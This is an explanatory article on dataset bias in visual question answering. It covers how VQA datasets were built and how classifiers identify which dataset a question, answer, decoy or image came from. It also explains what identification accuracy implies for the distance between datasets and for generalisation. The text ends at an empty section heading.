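# Dataset bias in visual question answering: identifying a dataset from its questions, and what that shows about generalisation

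## Visual question answering, its datasets, and what dataset bias means

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given image. For example, someone shows a system a photograph of a kitchen and asks how many chairs there are or what colour the cat is, and the system must reply with a word or short phrase. The task has attracted researchers in computer vision and language processing since the mid-2010s. It could help people who cannot see a photograph find out what is in it. It also looked like a good test of whether a machine takes in the details of a picture, because a question can ask about any part of the picture.

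Researchers train visual question answering (VQA) models on large datasets of images with questions and answers, and usually test them on examples held back from the same dataset. Every dataset has its own patterns. For example, its questions may open with the same few words, or its wrong answers may come from a short list. A model can learn these patterns and score well on the held-back examples while gaining little skill that carries over to questions from other sources. Researchers call this problem dataset bias, and one way to detect it is to check whether a simple classifier can tell which dataset a question came from.

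### A question, its answer and its decoys

Chao, Hu and Sha (2018), in *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering*, divide a multiple-choice example into four parts: the image (I), the question (Q), the correct answer (T) and the decoys (D), which are the wrong answers. In one of their examples, I is a photograph of a parade, Q is "Who leads the parade?", T is "Motorcycle cop", and the decoys are "The mayor", "The governor" and "The clowns". A second dataset pairs the same photograph with the question "What type of bike is this?" The options there include "No", "Bike for two" and "Kingfish", and the question alone is enough to rule out "No".

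In multiple-choice VQA, the system receives an image, a question and a list of options, and picks one option. In open-ended VQA, it receives only the image and the question. In practice, many open-ended models also choose from a list, but the list is the same for every question and has no decoys written for a particular one. The best model in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), built for the first large dataset, chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training and validation data, which covered 82.67% of all the answers there.

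Open-ended answers need a scoring rule that allows for disagreement, because one person will write "white" where another writes "off-white". Agrawal and colleagues asked ten people to answer each question and scored a model's answer like this:

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

Here n is the number of the ten annotators who gave that exact answer. An answer earns full marks if three or more annotators gave it, two thirds if two did, and nothing if nobody did. Before comparing answers, the scoring program puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and removes punctuation and articles. The answers must then match exactly, so "happy" scores zero if every annotator wrote "joyful". Agrawal and colleagues considered softer measures of word similarity but rejected them because they often group together words like "left" and "right".

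The rule also averages the score over the ten ways of leaving out one annotator, so that machine scores are comparable with human ones. An answer given by one annotator therefore earns 0.3, by two 0.6, by three 0.9, and by four or more 1. Under this scheme, people score 83.30% overall, 95.77% on yes/no questions, and 72.67% on questions that call for neither a yes or no nor a number. A model's accuracy is therefore better compared with the human figure for the same kind of question than with 100%.

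### How researchers made the datasets

Most of the standard datasets use photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, chosen to show several objects in everyday surroundings. For the first VQA dataset, VQA v1, Agrawal and colleagues showed COCO photographs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told the workers to imagine a smart robot that recognises objects and scenes, and to ask a question that would stump the robot but that any human could answer. For each image, three workers wrote one question each.

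The multiple-choice version of VQA v1 has 18 options per question. One is the most common answer from the ten annotators, and three are guesses by people who saw the question but not the image. Ten are the most popular answers in the whole dataset, including "yes", "no", "2" and "white", and the rest are answers to randomly chosen other questions. This is why "No" can be an option for a question about a type of bike, and "Kingfish" looks like one of the random answers.

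VQA v1 has strong regularities. For example, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built VQA v2 to weaken these regularities. They showed a worker an existing question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original image, and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24, often because the object the question asked about was too small or the alternative was too rare, such as a banana that is not yellow.

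Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) gave the crowd workers for *Visual Genome* stricter instructions. They asked for questions that start with a word such as *what*, *where* or *why*, avoid speculation, and have a clear answer only when the image is shown. Some workers wrote eight question-answer pairs about a whole image. Others wrote a pair from the description of one region, so that "yellow fire hydrant" became "What color is the fire hydrant?"

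Visual7W is a cleaned subset with decoys. Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) kept a question-answer pair only if at least two of three judges thought an average person could answer the question from the image, and they excluded yes/no questions. For each question with a written answer, workers who could see the correct answer but not the image wrote three plausible decoys with different meanings. For questions that begin with *which*, the correct answer and the decoys are boxes around objects in the image.

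Other datasets use questions generated by a program. Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015), in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, turned COCO's captions into questions, so that "A man is riding a horse" becomes "What is the man riding?" Every answer in their dataset, COCO-QA, is a single word, and about 70% of the questions ask about an object. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, generated questions from Visual Genome's scene graphs, which are structured records of the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. Their program used these records to fill in 524 question patterns, then discarded questions until the answers within each group were more evenly spread.

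For *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) generated the images as well as the questions. Each picture shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in a few colours, sizes and materials. A program composes questions about them from 90 families of templates, rejecting candidates until the answers in each family are roughly evenly distributed. This control makes the dataset less realistic, and Johnson and colleagues advise using it only alongside other datasets.

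The questions in all of these datasets were exercises, but those in VizWiz came from blind people who wanted to know the answers. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, took the photographs and questions from a phone application that let blind people photograph something and ask a question about it aloud. Many of the photographs are blurred, badly lit or badly framed, and crowd workers judged about 28% of the questions impossible to answer from the picture.

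The table gives the sizes and sources that the makers report, except for the number of COCO-QA images, which comes from Zhu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Questions | Who wrote the questions | Form of answer | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | 204,721 photographs; 50,000 clip-art scenes | 614,163; 150,000 | Crowd workers | Open-ended, or 18 options | All the photographs |
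| VQA v2 | About 200,000 | 1.1 million image-question pairs | Crowd workers (v1 questions, each with a second image where possible) | Open-ended | All |
| Visual Genome | 108,249 | 1.7 million | Crowd workers | Open-ended | About half |
| Visual7W | 47,300 | 327,939 | Crowd workers | Four options | All |
| COCO-QA | 69,172 | 117,684 | Program, from captions | One word | All |
| GQA | 113,000 | 22 million (1.7 million after balancing) | Program, from scene graphs | One of 1,878 answers | Some |
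| CLEVR | 100,000 computer renderings | 999,968 | Program, from templates | Short fixed list | None |
| VizWiz | 31,173 phone photographs | 31,173 | Blind people, by voice | Open-ended, or "unanswerable" | None |

Krishna and colleagues describe Visual Genome's images as the intersection of COCO and YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr images, which would put all of them in COCO. But *ReFormer* (2021), an image captioning paper whose experiments had to keep Visual Genome and COCO apart, puts the overlap between them at about 50,000 images. That fits with *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, which describes the 47,300 images of Visual7W as Visual Genome images that are also in COCO.

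VQA v1, VQA v2, Visual7W and COCO-QA all use COCO photographs, and Visual Genome and GQA use them in part. Differences between these datasets are therefore likely to be more in the text than in the images.

These datasets are old by the field's standards but are still in use. *PerceptionLM* (2025) lists VQA v2, Visual7W and CLEVR among the training data for a newer family of vision-language models, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such models, presents VQA v2 as a standard benchmark.

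### Name That Dataset

The identification test, which involves training a classifier to identify which dataset an example came from, is older than any of these collections. Torralba and Efros introduced it in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) as a game called Name That Dataset. They printed three images from each of twelve datasets then popular for object recognition, the task of finding objects such as cars or people in a picture, and invited readers to match the images to the datasets. Most people in their own laboratories got more than 75% right.

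They then trained a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. They trained it on 1,000 images per dataset, using simple numerical descriptions of each image such as a tiny thumbnail or a summary of its edges, and tested it on 300 other images per dataset, repeating the test 20 times. The best version identified the right dataset 39% of the time, compared with one in twelve, or 8%, for guessing. Accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

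Part of this result is expected, because the datasets differ in subject. One contains city streets and another contains single objects on plain backgrounds, and the classifier mostly confused datasets of the same general type. To remove this difference, Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five datasets. A classifier still identified a car's source dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The cars it placed most confidently shared features within each dataset, such as side views in Caltech-101, racing cars in ImageNet, and cars partly hidden behind small objects in LabelMe.

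A separate experiment measured how well classifiers work on datasets they were not trained on. Each classifier learned to find images containing a car from one of six datasets and was then tested on all six. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when images that contain a car are ranked above those that do not. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the other five.

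Individual results differed widely from the averages. The classifier trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 on its own dataset to 32.6 on the others, while the one trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7. When the task was to find people, the classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other datasets than on its own, 33.9 against 20.7, because two of the others were so easy. A change in score between datasets therefore depends both on how well the learning carried over and on how hard the new test is. The two experiments also do not establish a link between their results, since a classifier might recognise a dataset by some feature of its photographs that has no effect on finding cars.

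Torralba and Efros suggested four sources of bias. Selection bias arises when the makers of a dataset favour certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. Capture bias arises because photographers tend to photograph the same thing in the same way. Torralba and Efros noticed that almost every mug in an image search had its handle on the right. Label bias arises when annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Negative set bias concerns the examples without the object. If a dataset's pictures without boats also contain no water, a classifier can identify boats from the water alone.

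They tested only the last of these directly, by keeping each dataset's own pictures of cars but drawing the non-cars from all six datasets. Detection scores fell by 16 to 20% for three of the datasets and fell little or not at all for the others.

Decoys are VQA's close counterpart to negative sets, since a model learns from them what a wrong answer looks like. VQA v1 and Visual7W use decoys produced by quite different methods. VQA also has label bias, because annotators choose the wording of both questions and answers. In 2018, Chao and colleagues applied the game of identifying a dataset from its examples to VQA, giving the classifier questions and answers as well as images.

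Larger and more varied collections have not made it harder to identify which dataset an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the task on three collections of millions of web images. A modern neural network chose the correct collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They had expected lower accuracy because people find images from these collections hard to tell apart.

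### Two meanings of "bias"

In this line of research, a dataset is biased if it is a poor sample of what it is supposed to represent. Torralba and Efros concede that nobody can measure this directly. An unbiased picture of the visual world makes little sense without a specified observer and purpose, and comparing a dataset with the real world would require turning the world into a dataset first. Researchers can still compare datasets with each other, so Chao and colleagues use a working definition of bias as "any idiosyncrasies in the datasets that learning algorithms can overfit to", which results in poor performance on other datasets.

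"Bias" also has its everyday meaning of prejudice or stereotype about groups of people. Liu and He distinguish the two meanings with the example of an indoor furniture dataset, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. Conversely, a perfectly representative sample of photographs from a society where most nurses are women would show mostly female nurses, and a model trained on it could learn to predict that any nurse is a woman.

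Both meanings matter for VQA because one can produce the other. In *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) counted questions containing words such as "man" or "she" in five datasets: Visual Genome, Visual7W, VQA v2, GQA and OK-VQA (whose questions require outside knowledge). Each dataset had between 1.7 and 2.1 questions about men for every question about women. All five draw on COCO, in which earlier research had found more than twice as many images of men as of women. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the imbalance began with the choice of photographs. The preferences of question writers cannot be the whole explanation, because a program wrote GQA's questions and the ratio there is still 1.7. However, people wrote the image descriptions that the program used, and they may have added to the imbalance.

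Second, a model that answers from the wording of a question and neglects the image will repeat any stereotype in the usual answers. Hirota and colleagues found stereotyped answers in these datasets, often to questions that no image could answer, such as "What is the woman thinking?"

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *REVISE*, a tool for examining image datasets, likewise treat the portrayal of people, the choice of objects and the geography of a collection as intertwined. Geography enters VQA data through the annotators as well as the photographs. In Visual Genome, 93% of the workers were in the United States, and the data reflect what they thought worth asking and what they called the things they saw.

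## Testing whether a question gives away its dataset

Chao and colleagues ran their identification test on VQA v1 and Visual7W, then the two most popular multiple-choice VQA datasets. Both use COCO photographs, so the classifier has to rely mostly on the text.

### The experiment step by step

1. Draw equal samples. Chao and colleagues took 65,000 examples from each dataset and labelled each one with its dataset of origin. Together the samples gave 80,000 examples for training the classifier, 10,000 for validation (checking its settings) and 40,000 for the final test.
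2. Turn the image into numbers. They passed each photograph through ResNet-200, an image recognition network, and kept the output of its second-to-last layer.
3. Turn the text into numbers. They used word2vec, a method that gives every word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. They averaged the lists of all the words in a question to get one list for the question, and did the same for each answer option.
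4. Even out the decoys. They kept only three of VQA v1's 17 decoys per question, to match Visual7W, and averaged the three. Otherwise the number of decoys could have given the dataset away, because an average over 17 answers varies less from question to question than an average over three.
5. Train the classifier. They joined the lists for the parts under test and fed them to a neural network with one hidden layer of 8,192 units. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the example comes from one dataset and not the other.
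6. Score the classifier on the 40,000 test examples, then repeat the procedure with other parts of the example as input.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image | 52.3% |
| Question | 76.3% |
| Correct answer | 74.7% |
| Decoys | 95.8% |
| Question and correct answer | 79.8% |
| Question and decoys | 97.5% |
| Correct answer and decoys | 97.4% |
| Question, correct answer and decoys | 97.5% |
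| Nothing (random guessing) | 50.0% |

The photographs barely help identify a question's dataset. The question alone identifies it about three times in four, and the correct answer alone does so nearly as often. The decoys alone identify it 95.8% of the time. Adding the question to the decoys reduces the error rate from 4.2% to 2.5%, and then adding the correct answer brings no further improvement.

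The question score of 76.3% is high for such a crude method. Averaging the words discards their order, so "Is the dog behind the man?" and "Is the man behind the dog?" are identical to the classifier. Yes/no questions, which Visual7W lacks, explain only part of the score, which was still 69.7% after Chao and colleagues removed them from VQA v1.

### Turning accuracy into a distance

An accuracy such as 76.3% is easier to interpret as a distance between the two datasets. Let P(x) be the share of the questions in dataset P that are exactly x, and Q(x) the share in dataset Q. The total variation distance between them is

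TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible question. The distance is 0 if the two datasets contain the same mix of questions and 1 if no question could come from both. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, use an equivalent definition. Take any group of questions, such as all those longer than eight words, and compare the share of each dataset that falls into it. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any group can produce.

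For example, suppose that every question begins with either "What" or "Is". In dataset A, 60% begin with "What" and 40% with "Is". In dataset B, 90% begin with "What" and 10% with "Is". Each share differs by 0.3 between the datasets, so the distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.3. A classifier that sees only the first word does best by answering A for "Is" and B for "What". It will be right for 40% of A's questions and 90% of B's, or 65% overall if the test has equal numbers from each.

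The same reasoning works in general. For each question x, the best possible classifier names the dataset in which x is more common, so its accuracy on a balanced test is half the sum of the larger of P(x) and Q(x). The larger of two numbers is half their total plus half the gap between them. Summed over all questions, the totals contribute 1 and the gaps contribute the total variation distance, which gives

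best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

*Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) states the same identity in terms of the lowest possible error rate, (1 − TV) / 2.

No classifier can beat the best possible one, so an accuracy of *a* on a balanced test implies a distance of at least 2*a* − 1. The scores of Chao and colleagues give minimum distances of 0.05 for images, 0.53 for questions, 0.49 for correct answers, 0.92 for decoys and 0.95 for the question, correct answer and decoys together. Michel and Näf point out that the distance is also the fraction of one distribution that would have to change for it to match the other. Making the questions of the two datasets indistinguishable would therefore mean replacing at least 53% of the questions in one of them.

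These figures are minimums because the classifier may miss patterns that a better one would find. Converting an example into a short list of numbers can also lose differences but never adds any, so the distance between the lists is at most the distance between the original examples.

Visual7W has fewer than a quarter as many photographs as VQA v1. Someone with a list of the Visual7W photographs could identify most VQA v1 examples with certainty, and would score far above the classifier's 52.3%. The classifier had only general visual features. The two datasets differ a great deal in which photographs they contain, but hardly at all in the kind of scene shown. The kind of scene matters more for judging whether a model's skill will carry over.

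### Checking that the score is real

A classifier with enough capacity can memorise its training examples together with their labels, so only its accuracy on unseen examples is evidence that datasets differ. As a control in their work on web images, Liu and He randomly divided images from one collection, YFCC, into three fake datasets. With up to 10,000 images per set, a neural network learned to assign its training images to the three sets with 100% accuracy, but on held-out images it scored about 33%, which is chance.

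With 100,000 images per fake dataset, the network could no longer memorise the labels and training failed. When trained on 10,000 images from each real dataset, the network classified 43.2% of held-out images correctly. Accuracy rose to 72.4% when Liu and He randomly cropped, altered and blended the training images. These changes make memorising harder, so the gain suggests that the network was learning patterns shared by many images in a dataset.

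An easy control for an identification test on VQA data is to split a single dataset into two fake ones and see whether the classifier can tell them apart. It can also reveal a problem specific to VQA, where one photograph often has several questions (about seven in Visual7W). If some of a photograph's questions are in the training data and others are in the test data, the classifier may recognise the photograph rather than the style of the dataset. To check for this, the tester can put all the questions about each photograph into the same fake dataset, then divide the questions in each fake dataset at random into training and test data. A score above 50% would then mean that the classifier recognises individual photographs. Keeping all the questions about a photograph on the same side of the division between training and test data fixes the problem.

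Chance also affects any single score. A two-sample test decides whether two samples come from the same distribution, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) worked out how to use a classifier as one in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. If the two datasets were identical, accuracy on *n* held-out examples would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of √(1/(4*n*)), which is 0.25 percentage points for the 40,000 test examples of Chao and colleagues. The image score of 52.3% is about nine standard deviations above 50%, so the small difference between the photographs is almost certainly real. Questions about the same photograph are not fully independent, so the true margin of error is somewhat larger, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

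A smaller test could easily have missed the difference. With 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation would be 1.6 points, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives only about a 42% chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual 5% significance level. In their experiments, they used a small network to distinguish groups of machine learning papers by topic. The test detected the difference between topics in every trial, and wrongly found a difference in 0.2% of trials when both groups came from the same topic.

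Michel and Näf similarly subtract a margin for sampling error from the distance itself. Their method, applied to Chao and colleagues' scores, gives a distance of at least 0.04 for images and 0.52 for questions, with 95% confidence.

The calculations above also assume equal numbers of examples from each dataset. If 90% of the test examples came from VQA v1, a classifier that always answered "VQA v1" would score 90% without having learned anything. Michel and Näf give a version of the bound that avoids this problem by adding the accuracies on the two datasets and subtracting 1. The classifier that always answers "VQA v1" then gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

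Overall accuracy can miss a small group of unusual examples, even on a balanced test. Michel and Näf built an artificial case in which one dataset is a copy of the other except that 1% of its examples come from elsewhere. A classifier that picked the more probable dataset for each example did no better than guessing on 10,000 examples from each. But among the examples it gave at least a 70% probability of coming from the altered dataset, 75 did come from it and 13 did not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Testers who suspect that a dataset contains a few odd questions should therefore check the most confident predictions as well as overall accuracy.

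### Formatting marks and the strength of the classifier

A classifier may also succeed for a trivial reason, such as a symbol that appears in only one of the datasets. The clearest measurements of this effect come from research on chatbots. In October 2026, Suh and Chang applied the identification test to seven public collections of conversations between people and chatbots (*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*). The collections differ in how the conversations were collected. For example, WildChat recorded people using a free chatbot service, ShareChat gathered conversations that people had chosen to publish, and HH-RLHF contains conversations by crowd workers.

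Suh and Chang sampled 50,000 English conversations from each of the seven collections and hid the chatbots' replies. The language model Qwen2.5-7B converted the users' words into numbers, from which a simple classifier learned to identify the collection. The classifier was right for 53.3% of conversations, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. It recognised 86.0% of the HH-RLHF conversations but only 25.7% of those from an enlarged release of WildChat, which it most often confused with the original release.

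Before training, Suh and Chang removed markers that could reveal which collection a conversation came from. LMSYS, a collection from a site where people try out and compare chatbots, has a placeholder in place of names, which appears in 28.2% of its conversations. Half of the ShareChat conversations contain similar tags for removed text, links or dates. In a test with three collections, accuracy was 72.5% without the markers and 78.7% with them. Leaving the chatbots' replies in raised it to 94.2%. Putting all the text in lower case reduced accuracy only to 71.9%. A classifier given only the number of turns and the number of words by the user scored 38.8%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

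Formatting can give away which VQA dataset a question comes from, for example if one dataset keeps its writers' capital letters and question marks and another removes them. Images may carry traces of a particular file compression. Liu and He tested whether such traces explained their results by degrading all their images before training and testing. Heavy blurring lowered accuracy at identifying an image's dataset from 84.7% to 78.1%, and shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels lowered it to 68.4%. Compression traces should not survive this, so most of the signal must come from something else.

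Subject matter is a less trivial explanation, which Suh and Chang also tested. They sorted conversations by topic, the user's goal and how the user followed up, then selected subsets of two collections that matched in these categories and in length. Accuracy fell by only 3.0 to 6.0 points, to between 74.9% and 83.2% for the three pairs they tested, compared with 50% for guessing. The categories were broad, and they note that matching them does not remove all differences of meaning.

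The score also depends on how good the classifier is and how much training data it has. In the test with three collections, Suh and Chang got 69.7% with a small language model and 73.8% with one 28 times its size. Their score rose from 65.3% with 400 training conversations per collection to 72.5% with 40,000. Liu and He got 72.4% with a network that had only 7,000 adjustable parameters, 77.8% with AlexNet (a network from 2012), and 84.7% with a modern network.

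Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a more flexible classifier finds subtler patterns but needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for the test. Scores from different classifiers are therefore not directly comparable, and a higher score in a later study may reflect better methods rather than more biased data. Chao and colleagues got 76.3% using averaged word vectors, and a current language model would probably score higher on the same questions.

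People are much worse than classifiers at telling which dataset an example came from. Liu and He asked 20 machine learning researchers to sort the web images by dataset, and let them look through labelled examples for as long as they liked. They averaged 45.4%, against the network's 84.7%, and those with experience in computer vision did no better than the others. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that classifiers could also sort passages from large web text collections with high accuracy, even though several of the collections had been filtered in much the same way, while people did far worse. Reading through samples of a VQA dataset and noticing nothing odd is therefore weak evidence that it has no fingerprint.

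### Sorting questions among many benchmarks

Benchmarks for current vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, are much more varied than VQA v1 and Visual7W. Suzuki and Ozawa (2025), in *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, ran the identification test on 27 of them, 16 with multiple-choice questions and 11 with open-ended ones. They took up to 1,000 training examples from each benchmark, or 80% of its examples if it had fewer than 1,000. They converted the text to numbers with the language model DeBERTa and the images with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They then trained a linear classifier on these numbers, without further training DeBERTa or CLIP on the benchmarks.

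| What the classifier received | 11 open-ended benchmarks | 16 multiple-choice benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Question | 90.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer | 89.3% | 10.5% |
| Image and question | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| Image and answer | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| Question and answer | 95.8% | 54.0% |
| Image, question and answer | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 9.1% | 6.3% |

Random guessing would be right 1 time in 11 (9.1%) for the open-ended benchmarks and 1 time in 16 (6.3%) for the multiple-choice ones. Always naming one of the largest benchmarks would do slightly better, because some supplied more examples than others, but still much worse than the classifier.

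Images are far more useful for identifying the dataset here than in the test by Chao and colleagues. VQA v1 and Visual7W share their photographs, whereas the newer benchmarks include scanned documents, charts, scientific diagrams and medical images. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the image is a better clue to the dataset than the question is. The answers in this group are nearly useless as clues, and Suzuki and Ozawa's explanation is that they are mostly symbols with little content.

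They describe the questions in the open-ended group as somewhat uninformative because adding them to the image and answer did not raise the score. This is hard to reconcile with their figure of 90.0% for the question alone. The image and answer already gave 99.3%, which left almost no room for improvement.

Comparing scores across tests with different numbers of datasets requires adjusting for chance. One way is to subtract the chance level from the accuracy *a* and divide by the largest possible gain over chance, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect identification gives 1. For two datasets, the result is 2*a* − 1. For more than two, the adjusted score is only a rough guide, and differences between the classifiers still affect it.

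| Test | Datasets | Accuracy | Chance | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torralba and Efros, images | 12 | 39% | 8.3% | 0.33 |
| Chao and colleagues, questions | 2 | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Liu and He, images | 3 | 84.7% | 33.3% | 0.77 |
| Liu and He, images | 6 | 69.2% | 16.7% | 0.63 |
| Suzuki and Ozawa, open-ended questions | 11 | 90.0% | 9.1% | 0.89 |
| Suzuki and Ozawa, multiple-choice questions | 16 | 54.0% | 6.3% | 0.51 |
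| Suh and Chang, user messages | 7 | 53.3% | 14.3% | 0.46 |

After the adjustment, a score of 54.0% among 16 benchmarks is about as strong as 76.3% between two datasets. Scores also depend on which datasets are compared. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. The lowest score came from a trio that included LAION and DataComp, which draw on the same archive of web pages.

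The most difficult benchmark for Suzuki and Ozawa's classifier was MMStar, which *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced. Its makers wanted questions that a model can answer only with the image. They started from existing benchmarks and discarded every question that more than two of eight language models could answer without the image. They then used 16 vision-language models to grade the difficulty of the remaining questions and chose 1,500 by hand.

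Some of the difficulty comes from MMStar's reuse of questions from other benchmarks. According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), MMStar consists of 424 questions from SEEDBench, 366 from MMBench, 345 from MathVista, 196 from AI2D, 100 from MMMU and 69 from ScienceQA. All of these except MathVista were among the 16 benchmarks that the classifier had to tell apart, so about 77% of MMStar comes from benchmarks that were also possible answers in the test.

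The classifier still identified more than half of the MMStar examples, compared with about 6% for guessing. Suzuki and Ozawa suggest that over half of MMStar's data is distinct from the other benchmarks, but those questions cannot all be new, because only 23% of MMStar comes from a benchmark outside the test. The way the questions were selected is a more likely explanation. Difficult questions that need the image are more common in MMStar than in the benchmarks that supplied them, and a classifier can use this difference. Small format changes made while assembling MMStar could also have helped the classifier, although Suzuki and Ozawa took all their data from a toolkit that standardises the format.

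Copied questions also explain some of the classifier's other errors. It sometimes assigned questions from OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, to DocVQA, a benchmark about documents. OCRBench contains 50 questions taken from DocVQA.

### What a high score leaves open

Benchmarks with different purposes should be easy to tell apart. If a classifier confused a benchmark about medical images with one about charts, that would suggest a mistake in one of them. Suzuki and Ozawa therefore attribute most of their high classification scores to deliberate selection, and conclude that no single benchmark covers everything a vision-language model should be able to do. But they also found that benchmarks with similar aims, such as two that test reading text in images, were easy to separate, and they suspect unintended bias in those cases.

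This defence is weaker for VQA v1 and Visual7W, since both are presented as tests of general question answering about everyday photographs. It still explains part of the result. For example, Visual7W deliberately excludes yes/no questions. But no such purpose explains why the decoys identify the dataset 95.8% of the time.

Chao and colleagues concluded from their identification scores that nobody should expect a VQA system trained on one of these datasets to work well on the others. They did find large losses when they measured direct transfer, but the conclusion does not follow from the identification scores alone. A fixed VQA model's accuracy on a dataset is the share of that dataset that falls within the set of all examples the model answers correctly. By the definition of total variation distance, its accuracies on two datasets therefore cannot differ by more than the distance between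 them, measured on whole examples. A small distance would guarantee a small loss, but an identification test gives only a minimum for the distance. A high score means that a large loss is possible, and whether one happens depends on whether the model relies on the things that differ.

Suppose someone copies VQA v1 and adds the word "please" to the end of every copied question. A classifier would separate the two datasets perfectly, and the distance between them would be 1. A VQA model that ignored the extra word would score the same on both.

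In practice, models often transfer less well between datasets that are easier to tell apart. Suh and Chang trained models to imitate the users in each of their collections and measured how much worse the models predicted users' messages from another collection. Across the 21 pairs, the loss was larger when a classifier could separate the pair more easily, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for two families of models. This is good evidence that an identification test can give a quick warning before any training. The evidence comes from text conversations, though, and HH-RLHF, the collection written by crowd workers, was involved in the most separable pairs and in many of the largest losses. Suh and Chang also caution that a classifier's success doesn't show which collection is the most representative or what caused the difference.

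Suzuki and Ozawa found that an easily identified benchmark can still be a good one. They ranked 27 models on each of 26 benchmarks and averaged the ranks. Of the existing benchmarks, AI2D, a set of questions about scientific diagrams, agreed best with the average ranking, although the classifier identified it easily. MMStar, the hardest to identify, came second. Suzuki and Ozawa suggest that AI2D makes up for its narrow range of images by testing varied skills, including reading text, reasoning and general knowledge.

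A score near 50% does not show that two datasets are unbiased. The photographs in VQA v1 and Visual7W are hard to tell apart because both sets come from COCO, which took its images from Flickr. If Flickr users photograph some subjects much more often than others, both datasets will have the same imbalance, and a test that compares only these two cannot detect it. Comparing either dataset with VizWiz, whose photographs are often blurred, would probably give a much higher score.

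## Finding out what gives the dataset away

A high score on the identification test shows that two datasets differ, but not how. The simplest way to find out is to remove one suspected difference from the data, retrain the classifier from scratch and see how far its accuracy falls. Retraining is essential because a classifier trained on the original data may have relied on the strongest cue and neglected weaker ones, so testing it on the reduced data would understate how well the remaining cues can identify the dataset.

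### Removing the yes/no questions

Chao and colleagues suspected that the type of question gave the dataset away. Most questions in Visual7W begin with *what*, *where*, *how*, *when*, *why* or *who*. VQA v1 also has many yes/no questions, which rarely begin with one of those words. They deleted the yes/no questions from VQA v1, which cut its training set from 248,349 questions to 153,047, and called the result VQA−. Then they repeated the test against Visual7W.

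| What the classifier received | With yes/no questions | Without them (VQA−) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 76.3% | 69.7% |
| Question and correct answer | 79.8% | 73.8% |
| Question, correct answer and decoys | 97.5% | 96.9% |

The fall of 6.6 points for the question alone is about what we would expect if yes/no questions almost always gave the dataset away. They made up 38% of VQA v1, or about 19% of a test with equal numbers from each dataset. A classifier that recognised all of them and was right on 69.7% of everything else would score 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.697, or about 75.5%, close to the actual score of 76.3%.

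The other questions still give away their dataset more than two times in three. Chao and colleagues suggest that the questions differ in phrasing, for example in length or vocabulary. Question type may still play a part, because the six question words occur with different frequencies in the two datasets, and VQA− has hardly any "when" questions. A stricter test would draw the same number of "what" questions, "where" questions and so on from each dataset. Accuracy above 50% on that test would be better evidence of a difference in phrasing.

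With the decoys included, removing the yes/no questions made almost no difference, even though the question-only scores show that question type is not a weak cue. The decoys identify nearly every example, so the classifier loses little when another cue is removed. In the original test, leaving out the decoys lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 79.8%, while leaving out the question or the correct answer lowered it by at most 0.1 points. Removing a cue shows only what it adds to the remaining cues, so a tester should also try each cue alone.

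Chao and colleagues say the decoys reveal the dataset so strongly because their creators can use almost any word or phrase as a wrong answer. A more specific reason may be that ten of the 17 decoys in VQA v1 come from a fixed list of popular answers. The test used three of the 17, and if Chao and colleagues drew those three at random, about 95% of the VQA v1 examples had at least one decoy from that list. The list includes "yes" and "no", so those words remained among the decoys after the yes/no questions were deleted. The direct transfer results also suggest that the decoys matter, since models lost much less accuracy in moving between the datasets when both received new decoys from the same automatic procedure.

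### Perplexity and sentence structure

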